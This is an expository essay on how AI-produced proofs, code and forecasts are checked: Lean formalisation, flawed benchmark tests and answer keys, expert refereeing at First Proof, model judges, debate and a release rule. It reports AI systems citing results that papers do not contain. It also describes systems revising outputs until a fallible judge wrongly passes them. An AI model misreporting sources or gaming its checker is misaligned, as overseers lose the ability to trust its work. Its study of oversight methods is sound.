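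This example shows that Lean can accept the formal version of a bad proof, but Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the company has confirmed the discrepancy.

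If OpenAI is right, it released one proof that a machine has checked and another that nobody has fully checked. The machine-checked proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement matches the official problem. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work still needs a human referee to check the four-derivative version.

The formalisation does give the paper some indirect support. In both examples, Lean verified a different limit that could serve the same purpose in the overall proof. If the four-derivative estimate turned out to be false, a corrected paper could probably use the five-derivative one. But two examples from a 166-page paper don't show how much of the remaining argument the code covers, and a mistake elsewhere might be harder to repair.

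### The official problem and the one experts cared about

OpenAI's proof relies on an external force acting on the fluid. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem, written in 2000, allows such a force in one of its options, C. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most experts had been thinking about fluids without one. Within two weeks of the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without an external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but that the main problem for the equations was not.

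The force was not a mistranslation, since OpenAI mentioned it in the announcement and said that the result established statement C. People disagree about whether it makes the result unnatural. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop an approach using external forces, pointed out that all known fluids are subject to some force. Silvestre objects that the version with a force has turned out to be a different problem from the one mathematicians wanted to solve. Howlett adds that the force OpenAI's method needs is contrived and unlike anything that could occur in the real world.

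Engineers would call this a problem of validation. The proof can satisfy the official specification exactly and still leave open the question that made many people care about the specification. To avoid this, the organisers would have had to write a different problem in 2000, when few people expected a solution that worked by choosing the force. A more careful translation of the official problem into Lean would not have helped.

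### Objects that don't exist

A translation can also go wrong because the original text refers to something that doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook author who defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1.

The algebra is fine, but x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so there is no such n and therefore no r. A model could still translate the passage into Lean using the standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Then n would be 0 and r would be 1, and Lean would accept the identity, which becomes 4 = 4. A reader might take this as confirmation that the author's definition makes sense.

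In this case the mistake is easy to see. For a more general family of definitions, where the equation can be any from a long list of polynomial equations with nine or more unknowns, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. With such a device, an algorithm could test n = 0, then n = 1 and so on until it found a suitable n, but if there were none, the search would never end. They conclude that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

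Like the undecidability of halting, this result applies to procedures that must give the right answer for every input. A translator can refuse a definition until the author has proved that the object exists, which mathematicians are normally expected to do anyway. The theorem rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't show that any particular statement, such as statement C of the Navier–Stokes problem, is too hard for people to check.

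### Tests and answer keys that reject correct work

Most software has no formal specification, so benchmarks use tests instead. In SWE-bench, a model's patch counts as solving the described problem only if it passes all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The model doesn't see these tests. They come from the project's own fix, so they may reject other correct fixes.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found flawed tests in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a patch that fixed the problem without creating that function would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

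The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI looked at problems that models kept failing, and tests that reject correct patches are bound to be more common there. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall figure would be 16.4%, but the audit provides no evidence about them. OpenAI later reported that about 30% of the 731 tasks in the public set of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken. That figure covers the whole public set, so comparing it with 59.4% doesn't show that SWE-bench Verified was worse.

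Answer keys can have the same problem. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Epoch corrected the collection. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version, having found errors in 147 of the 350 problems (42%). It revised 135 of these and removed the other 12.

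Stump and colleagues also found errors in their own benchmark, for which 49 mathematicians wrote research-level questions. An AI review flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and the removal of three questions. Later rounds of testing led them to correct four more answers. In three of those cases, GPT-5.5 Pro had given the right answer and been marked wrong.

The way people build hard benchmarks makes errors in the answer key more likely. The organisers in Leipzig accepted a question only if at most three of five models gave the same answer as its author. This is a sensible way to exclude easy questions, but a question whose listed answer is wrong will usually pass too, since the better models won't give that answer.

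As models improve, a larger share of their apparent failures will come from errors in the answer key. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. It will appear to fail 145 questions, including the 50 with wrong keys. That 5% of the benchmark accounts for about a third of the apparent failures, so someone who studies them to learn what the model can't do will often be looking at the benchmark's errors.

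### Tests and answer keys that accept bad work

Auditing failed problems is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but finding tests that accept bad work requires looking at outputs that passed.

In METR's 2026 study, maintainers found about half of the passing patches unfit to merge. In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests, but METR judged that none of the patches it reviewed could be merged as they were. Common problems included too few new tests, missing documentation and poor formatting.

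The difference between "none" and "about half" doesn't measure how much models improved in a year, because the studies used different tasks and reviewers, and 18 tasks is a small sample. Both studies still show that test scores are higher than the share of work that a project can accept without changes. How much this gap matters depends on why the work was rejected. A patch rejected for poor formatting solved the problem that the benchmark described and may take only minutes to fix.

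Code that doesn't work can also pass some tests. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Liu and colleagues wrote more thorough tests for a standard coding benchmark. A substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct then failed. The problem descriptions hadn't changed, so these programs had always been wrong on inputs that the original tests didn't include.

An answer key can accept bad work too, because it checks the final answer and not the reasoning. A model may guess correctly or make two mistakes that cancel out. The Leipzig organisers tried to prevent this by asking for answers that were impossible to guess. They sometimes found this hard, because several questions turned out to have only a few plausible answers.

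Bad work that passes a check is harder to find than good work that fails one, because nobody involved has much reason to look again. A programmer whose good patch fails has a reason to complain, and if a model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer, somebody may recheck the answer key.

### How far people can close the gap

The best reply is that people can narrow specification gaps a great deal, even if no algorithm can remove them in general. Eigner and colleagues propose that a person first fix the exact wording of each claim, so that an AI system can't later replace it with something easier to prove. Each tool then gets its own version of the claim, written from that wording and never copied from another tool's. Finally, an auditor, which may be an AI system, translates each version literally back into English and compares it with the original claim.

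The auditor also changes parts of the problem to see whether the verdict changes. This could have caught the faulty specification from the sorting example, which required the output to be in order but not to contain the original items. If the auditor replaced an item in the output with another number that kept the list in order, the output would still pass, which would show that the check never compared the items with the input.

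At the end, the auditor proposes one of five labels for each claim:

- faithful, if the auditor found no difference
- proof changed, if the claim holds by another argument
- statement changed, if the artefact establishes something else
- undecided, if nobody can tell whether the two match
- not proven, if a faithful attempt failed

Under these labels, the main Navier–Stokes theorem would be "proof changed", if its formal statement is faithful, and Lemma 8.6 would be "statement changed". That would have been more informative than reporting that the code compiled. People make the final decisions about ambiguous wording and mismatches. The procedure seems sensible, but Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches it catches or how long it takes, and they didn't run the audit stage on their two-claim example.

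Mathematicians would find independent formalisation the most natural part of this approach. Two people or systems translate the same claim separately, and someone compares the results. For a short problem, experts can also write the formal statement themselves, as Jiang and colleagues note experts did when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

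A machine can give only limited help with the comparison. A proof that the two formal statements are equivalent does not show that they mean the same thing, because any two proved theorems are trivially equivalent. Each is true whether or not the other is assumed. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator who changes "there are infinitely many odd numbers" to "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true, so Lean would accept a proof that one holds exactly when the other does. To catch the mistake, somebody has to compare the definitions inside the statements and notice that 9 is odd but not prime.

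Independent translators can also make the same mistake. Eigner and colleagues mention that separately written programs are known to fail in correlated ways, and in their own system one AI model writes every version and performs the audit. Two translators who both take 0.37 to be exact will agree, and both may be wrong about what the author meant.

Hidden tests make it harder for a model to write code that handles only the cases it has seen, but they can't detect failures on inputs they don't include. Hiding the tests also makes an incomplete task description a bigger problem. If the description leaves out a function name the tests require, such as `get_annotation`, a programmer who can't read the tests has no way to find it out. Test writers could avoid this by checking what the program does rather than the names of its internal functions. But somebody still has to decide which behaviour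 matters, and METR's reviewers rejected patches for faults, such as missing documentation, that running a program rarely reveals.

Audits can find errors of every kind, but their reliability depends on the auditor, and they usually cover only part of the material. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking of whether the translations were faithful. A member of the Lean community examined one book, for which the project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and reported that he couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. His comment doesn't give an error rate for all 26 books, but it is strong evidence that the AI checkers missed obvious problems in that one.

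Jiang and colleagues describe FormalAlign, a model that scores how closely a formal statement matches its informal source. They think such scores could reduce human review but don't establish that the two statements mean the same thing. Human review is slow, though. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts at once, and Eigner and colleagues report that only about 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations. If comparing a manuscript with its formal version takes even a few days, nobody will do it for most of the manuscripts.

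Human auditors also miss flaws. SWE-bench Verified is called "Verified" because software developers screened its problems in 2024 for vague descriptions and unfair tests. A later audit by OpenAI found at least 82 flawed problems among the 500 they had approved.

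## Judgement by experts and by other models

A program can't check most of what AI systems produce, so somebody has to read it. A research proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, for example, either establishes its theorem or doesn't, but often only a few specialists can tell which. AI developers increasingly also use other models as readers, because models are faster and cheaper than specialists. Proofs are useful for comparing specialists with models, because a careful panel can usually determine afterwards which judged correctly.

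### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on problems from unpublished work. In February 2026 they posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up. OpenAI thought at least six of its attempts were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those. The organisers did not grade the entries. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some were nearly impossible to vet.

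*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter experiment. Each of its ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Four AI systems had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The others were *harnesses*, programs that call publicly available models and assemble an answer from the replies. A technical failure prevented one harness from submitting an answer to one problem, which left 39 submissions.

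Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to read the submissions. Two or three experts refereed each submission without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their recommendations into a verdict. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. It failed if it needed major revisions or if its strategy was not clearly salvageable. When referees couldn't decide between minor and major revisions, the editors told them to consider whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

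| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Someone who believed every submission would have been wrong more often than right, although several failed submissions included a note that they were partial.

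The failures were hard to spot from the writing. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems tended to work out routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the difficult ones. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain and that was essentially the statement it had to prove. All three referees noticed. On a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow, the same model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of cases with probability zero. The problem's difficulty lay entirely in those exceptions, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

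### How far the referees agreed

The referees seem to have agreed almost completely on which submissions failed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, later turned the referee reports into a test for model judges. They dropped one system whose proofs contained many errors, apparently Momus, and kept only the submissions that every referee had failed or every referee had called essentially flawless. This left 13 failures and 3 flawless proofs. The other three systems had received 13 failing verdicts in total, so it appears that no referee passed any of those submissions. But only 3 of the three systems' 16 passing submissions were essentially flawless in every referee's opinion.

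Most of the disagreement was therefore about how much work a correct proof still needed. On a problem in computability theory, for example, one referee asked for minor revisions to ProofCouncil's solution and another called it essentially flawless. The closest decision was on a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. ProofCouncil's proof relied on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature but that no paper contains. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time trying to prove it, and debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions.

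This level of agreement is probably higher than readers of new mathematics can expect. The referees worked at the same meeting and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, though the editors told them to reach their own judgements. In their comments, they also compared the submissions with the human solutions. A referee who knows the right answer can quickly reject an attempted proof of the opposite statement, as happened twice with Momus, but nobody has that advantage with an open problem.

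### Penalties for wrong proofs

In the June test, a system lost nothing by submitting a doubtful proof, but at least two experts then had to read it. For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores so that systems would have a reason to return no answer instead of a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a correctness scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for declining to answer and 0.5 as the threshold for a correct solution.

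Suppose for simplicity that a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system whose proof has probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by submitting it, so it should submit only if p is above one half. If a wrong proof scored −L instead, the threshold would be L/(1 + L). An organiser who wanted to see only proofs with at least a 90% chance of being right would need a penalty of 9 points.

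Five systems took part, and thirty experts graded their anonymous solutions at Carnegie Mellon University. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, up from six in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Humanize, which runs on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none. Anthropic's harness, Siege, used the option to decline most often, returning no answer on five problems, and was right on three of the other five. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and was right on 70%, so Siege's answers, at 60%, were no more reliable than those of a system that never declined, although five answers are too few to show much.

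In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees also scored exposition and attribution separately. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. These faults don't make a proof wrong, but they make it slower to check. A referee who comes across a missing or false citation has to find out whether the claimed result exists.

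An average score can hide disagreement about correctness. A score of 0.5 may come from two referees who both saw a small flaw, or from one who found the proof perfect and another who gave it 0. First Proof published the individual reports, so readers can check which happened for any given solution.

### How much there is to read

GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to produce. In June, thirty experts worked for two days, a total of 60 working days, or about a day and a half for each submission of 12 pages or fewer. New results are often much longer.

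In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians explained the 125-page disproof in a companion paper. A week after the disproof was published, other researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). People who build on a proof have to understand at least the part they use, so reuse provides some further checking.

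Few proofs are likely to receive this much attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or families of problems, after trying about 4,000. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that many of the papers are over 100 pages long and that only 127 of the 372 solutions came with code a machine can check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes about half of the manuscripts as unverified at release. The first figure counts solutions and the second counts manuscripts, but on either count a large part of the release depended on human readers. OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs for all ten results it released in August.

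OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, which left 719. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. An AI-generated summary above Roberts' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* also mentions corrections. Experts can't have read all the manuscripts yet, so three withdrawals out of 722 don't show that the error rate is very low. At First Proof's pace, refereeing 719 manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days, even if none were longer than 12 pages.

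Experts have less to read when a proof is released only as formal code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, that appeared in November 2026 as a Lean formalisation of reportedly 17 million lines with a short note. Nobody will read all that code, but a kernel can check it, and experts can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement. The same month, Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid flow can break down without an external force, the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI had left open. The proof has a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but when the *Notes* appeared, its numerical part had not been released and nobody had independently checked the proof.

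### How a model judges a proof

A model judge can compare an output with a known solution. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes a judge that compared AI proofs with human ones and flagged 29 errors. Two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the human proof covered a case about cubes that the statement didn't require, and the judge flagged the AI proofs for omitting it. The experts reviewed every flagged error but only 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classed as taking a genuinely different path, so the study is more informative about correct proofs the judge rejected than about flawed proofs it accepted.

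Comparing only the final results takes less work but can give credit for a lucky guess. In *Continual Graph Memory*, a model compared a system's results on the third First Proof batch with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs.

A new result has no known solution, so the judge may work from a *rubric*, a written description of each grade. The rubric describes what counts as an error, but the judge still has to find the errors. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), the judge grades a prose proof and its code separately as correct, partial or having major issues. One version of the instructions also includes reviews by other AI systems, with a warning that they may be wrong.

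A judge can also compare candidates with each other, for instance in a tournament between several proofs of the same theorem. This helps to pick the best candidate, but the winner will still be wrong if all the candidates are. In a test reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave severity scores to 17 proofs in which conference reviewers had found a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. For a randomly chosen pair with one proof from each group, the flawed proof had the worse score with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for random scores. Accepting or rejecting proofs also requires a cut-off score, and the 0.81 doesn't determine the rates of false accepts and false rejects at that cut-off.

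### How many errors model judges find

Barkallah and colleagues measured this on proofs with known errors. They report *recall*, the share of known errors that the judge finds, and *precision*, the share of its objections that match a known error. They also proposed a method, pseudo-formalisation, for making a prose proof easier to judge:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules. Each states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary language, and no chain of modules may lead back to itself.
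2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
3. Another call to the model sorts the objections and decides which are serious enough to count.
4. The whole procedure can run several times, and a proof fails if any run finds an error.

The method is meant to help with long proofs, because models tend to perform worse the more text they take in at once. The modules also expose small changes in meaning. In one competition problem, a proof first showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative, but later treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The checker caught the error because the earlier conclusion and the later argument appeared side by side.

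On 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems, eight runs of either this method or a plain model judge found around 90% of the incorrect steps. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors, and eight runs of either method found only about 60% of them. The judges raised several other objections per paper. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors hadn't disclosed, so the measured precision on this set is a lower bound.

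Their third test, FirstProofGradingBench, consists of the 16 First Proof submissions on which the referees agreed. The 13 flawed ones contain 24 errors. A single run of pseudo-formalisation, using GPT-5.5, found 66% of these errors with a precision of 77%. A plain judge using the same model found 54% with a precision of 76%, a difference of about three errors. GPT-5.5 was also used to match objections to errors, so its mistakes may have affected the scores.

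A judge needs to find only one serious error to reject a bad proof, so the rate at which bad proofs pass could be lower than the 34% of errors that the new method missed. But the set had only three correct proofs, too few to show much about how often such a judge would reject good work.

Translation into modules, like translation into Lean, may produce a version that differs from the original, as happened with the formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof. Barkallah and colleagues try to prevent this by having the model compare the two and repair any differences. Unlike Lean, their method gives no guarantee even when the translation is perfect, because a model still decides whether each step follows.

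### Errors that the writer and the judge share

The same error that leads a model to write a false step may lead it to accept that step when checking a proof. First Proof's second batch contains a likely example. One problem was to determine when a weighted average of random zeros and ones is likely enough to reach its expected value. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution relied on two lemmas, one comparing weighted with ordinary averages and one estimating the ordinary ones, and attributed both to papers that don't contain them. The UCLA harness, which used the same model, submitted a proof that relied on the same kinds of lemma, again with false attributions. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas. The harness's attempt cost $637, compared with $16 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's.

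ProofCouncil also ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, but it used models from Google and Anthropic as well, and its solution passed. This is what one would expect if different models miss different errors, but one problem isn't enough to show that the other models were the reason it passed.

Many systems have a model check its own work repeatedly. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how Nemotron, a family of open models from Nvidia, can attempt olympiad problems this way. The model writes 128 proofs, checks each distinct one 64 times, and accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks finish and all of them find it correct. Repeated checks cannot catch an error that the model never recognises, so the developers counted a problem as solved only if a separate jury of models gave the proof full marks.

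Barkallah and colleagues cite a related failure that Dang and colleagues call a "cognitive well", in which the judge misses the same basic mistake in a family of candidate proofs. To counter this, Dang and colleagues have the model check a lemma without the surrounding argument. This can help if the surrounding text made the lemma look plausible. If the model accepts the lemma even in isolation, finding the mistake will probably require outside evidence, such as a counterexample, the text of a cited paper or an expert's judgement.

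### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a judge to assess arguments too long or difficult to check alone. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and the judge decides which model is right. They hoped the attacker would find the weak point, so that the judge would only have to examine that.

Suppose a model reports the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The critic asks the model for the value halfway through. If the critic thinks this value is wrong, they turn to the first half of the calculation, and otherwise to the second half. Each round halves the disputed part. After ten rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge can check.

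Debate has helped in experiments where the judge could verify part of what the debaters claimed. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, and marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. Compared with having neither the story nor a debate, debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. Debate should catch errors like the false citation of Guth's paper, because a critic only has to point out that the paper contains no such theorem, and the judge can open the paper to check.

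Other errors are harder for the critic to demonstrate. ProofCouncil's matroid proof assumed a statement that was probably true but that nobody had proved. A critic could object to the missing proof but couldn't produce a counterexample, so the judge would need a rule about who has to supply the evidence. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a harder case, the obfuscated argument, in which the critic is confident that a long argument is wrong but can't tell which step fails. Halving the argument doesn't help because the critic doesn't know which half to dispute, whereas in the calculation above the critic could work out the right value at the halfway point.

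Debate also can't expose an error that both models share. The jury in the Nemotron evaluation used a limited form of debate. If its members' scores differed too much, each graded the proof again after reading the others' assessments, and the lowest new score counted. One member's valid objection could therefore lead the others to lower their scores or decide the result by itself, but the jury couldn't discuss an error that no member had detected.

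### Many attempts at one judge

Suppose a system can't solve a problem but keeps producing bad proofs until one passes, and the judge wrongly passes 1% of bad proofs, independently each time. The chance that it rejects all of the first 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To keep the chance of accepting any of 100 independent bad proofs below 5%, a judge could pass no more than about 0.05% of bad proofs. Nemotron's procedure allows up to eight rounds of 128 attempts, or 1,024 in all. If all 1,024 were bad and independent, a judge that passed one bad proof in a thousand would still let at least one through about 64% of the time.

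Real attempts aren't independent. If a system makes the same mistake every time and the judge always recognises it, a hundred attempts are no more dangerous than one. But these systems often revise a proof in response to the judge's objections. A revision may fix the error, or it may only remove the part the judge noticed. If the error remains, each round brings the proof closer to one the judge will wrongly accept.

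The same arithmetic applies when a company tries many problems and publishes only its successes. OpenAI released solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems. If its system had produced one bad proof for each of the roughly 3,600 others, a judge with a 1% false-accept rate would have added about 36 false results to the release. The real number may be far lower, but outsiders can't estimate it because OpenAI has not published data on the problems its system failed to solve.

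### A rule for when to release an output

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a rule that accounts for repeated attempts. It compares each new score from the judge with the scores of known failures, and releases an output only after enough evidence has built up. The rule's guarantee is "always valid", meaning it holds however long the system continues and whenever it stops.

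Before using the system, its developers run it on practice tasks and have a more reliable checker, such as a larger set of tests, identify the wrong outputs. They keep the wrong outputs that the judge scored highly. Suppose this gives a pool of 99 failures. When a new output arrives, the rule calculates

p = (1 + number of failures in the pool that scored at least as high) / 100

If 3 failures scored at least as high as the new output, p is 0.04. A small p means that few known failures scored this high.

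The rule starts with an evidence total of 1 and multiplies it by a factor that depends on each score's p. A simple choice of factor is 1/(2√p), a version of Cho and Sun's formula without its upper limit. A p of 0.04 gives a factor of 2.5, while a mediocre score with p = 0.64 gives 0.625 and reduces the total. Release requires a total of at least 1/0.05 = 20, which limits false releases to 5%. Four scores in a row with p = 0.04 would be enough, since 2.5^4 is about 39. A single score is never enough, because p can't be below 0.01 and so the factor can't exceed 5.

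The 5% limit holds because a gambler can't make money on average from games that are fair or worse. On a task the system can't solve, the average factor is at most 1, so the total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays such games. If she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, she could stop there and leave with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible.

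The average factor is at most 1 only under the strong assumption that, on tasks the system can't solve, a new output is no more likely to get a high score than a random member of the pool, whatever has happened so far. Cho and Sun choose high-scoring failures to make this plausible, but the assumption can fail if the tasks become harder or the system learns from the judge's feedback how to get high scores. They prove that if the distribution of p is off by at most ε at each step, and no factor exceeds M, the limit on false releases rises from α to α(1 + Mε)^T after T steps. In the example, with M = 5 and ε = 0.01, the 5% limit rises to about 8% after ten attempts. After a hundred it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

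Even when the assumption holds, the 5% limits only how often the rule releases an output on tasks that the system can't solve. The share of released outputs that are wrong can be higher. Suppose 400 of 1,000 tasks are unsolvable for the system, so the rule releases outputs on at most 20 of them. If it also releases outputs on 360 of the other 600 tasks, and 36 of those are wrong because it stopped too early, then up to 56 of 380 releases are wrong, or about 15%. This share rises if more of the tasks are unsolvable.

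The rule can't improve the judge either. If correct outputs get the same scores as the failures in the pool, the rule avoids most false releases by releasing very few outputs at all, including on at most 5% of the solvable tasks.

Cho and Sun tested the rule on short Python problems, with ten attempts by a small model on each. A few visible tests served as the judge, and a larger hidden set determined which programs were correct. The rule released wrong programs too early less often than rules that stopped when the model seemed confident or its scores became stable. The hidden tests made it easy to collect known failures for the pool. For research proofs, experts would have to read enough convincing but wrong proofs to fill the pool, and developers would need a new pool whenever they changed the model or the judge.

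## What is learned only by using the output

A proof is right or wrong from the day its author finishes it, even if nobody has read it. A forecast that a party will win next year's election is different, because no reader today can establish whether the party will win. The case for downstream tests starts from outputs like this one:

1. Some outputs are correct only because of facts that come later.
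2. Those facts aren't available when the output is produced.
3. So no production-time check can settle whether these outputs are correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is hard to dispute. The first premise is true of some outputs but only partly true of others.

Forecasts are the best example of outputs that can't be verified when they are produced, since a forecast that a party will win an election comes true only if the party wins. But if the specification asks only that the forecast make good use of today's polls, an expert can judge it today.

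Advice can be only partly verified when it is given. If a chatbot recommends a television, the buyer can look up whether it has the resolution the chatbot claims, but whether the buyer will be glad of the purchase depends on what happens afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the value of an AI system's help often lies in the consequences of what people do with it, not in the output itself.

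The premise is false as stated for drug candidates. A molecule's effect on the body depends on chemistry and biology that already exist, but people usually can't predict it from what they know, so they have to test the drug. Research ideas are similar. Whether a new method beats an old one on an existing dataset may already be determined, but a researcher finds out by running the experiment. In both cases the evidence comes later, though a good enough simulation could in principle supply it sooner.

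Even if all the premises hold, the argument shows only that a check made when an output is produced can't settle whether the output is right. Such a check can still reveal that two forecasts contradict each other, or that a drug candidate kills healthy cells in a dish. The same test can also count as a check before use or as a test through use, depending on whose use is meant. A clinical trial tests an AI system's suggestion by using it, but the trial takes place before later patients rely on the approved drug.

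### Why one event can't verify a forecast

Most useful forecasts are probabilities, and a single event doesn't show whether a probability was right. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (P − Y)^2, where P is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7, another gives it 0.9, and the event happens. Their scores are (0.7 − 1)^2 = 0.09 and (0.9 − 1)^2 = 0.01, so the second forecaster looks better. If the event hadn't happened, the scores would have been 0.49 and 0.81. If the true probability was 0.7, the second forecaster was overconfident but would still get the better score 70% of the time.

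The average score gives the right ranking. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected scores are:

- for the forecast of 0.7, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- for the forecast of 0.9, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

The true probability always has the lowest expected score, so forecasters can't expect to gain by reporting something other than what they believe.

The average becomes reliable only after many forecasts. Suppose both forecasters repeat their forecasts for independent events, each with a true probability of 0.7. The first forecaster scores better if fewer than 80% of the events happen. The chance of this is about 62% after 10 events, 92% after 50 and 98% after 100. It would take about 900 events to distinguish a forecaster who says 0.70 from one who says 0.75 with 95% reliability.

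Real events are often not independent. Fifty forecasts about seats in the same election can all go wrong because of one polling error, so they provide much less evidence than fifty forecasts about unrelated events. Some questions are also easier than others. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) allows for differences in difficulty by measuring how much a model's Brier score improves on the score of a crowd of forecasters on the same question.

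### Checking forecasts against each other

Inconsistent forecasts can be detected immediately. Suppose a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election. If it paid 60 cents for a ticket on each candidate, worth a dollar if that candidate won, the trader who sold it both tickets would collect $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar. The trader would make at least 20 cents whoever won, so the two probabilities can't both be right.

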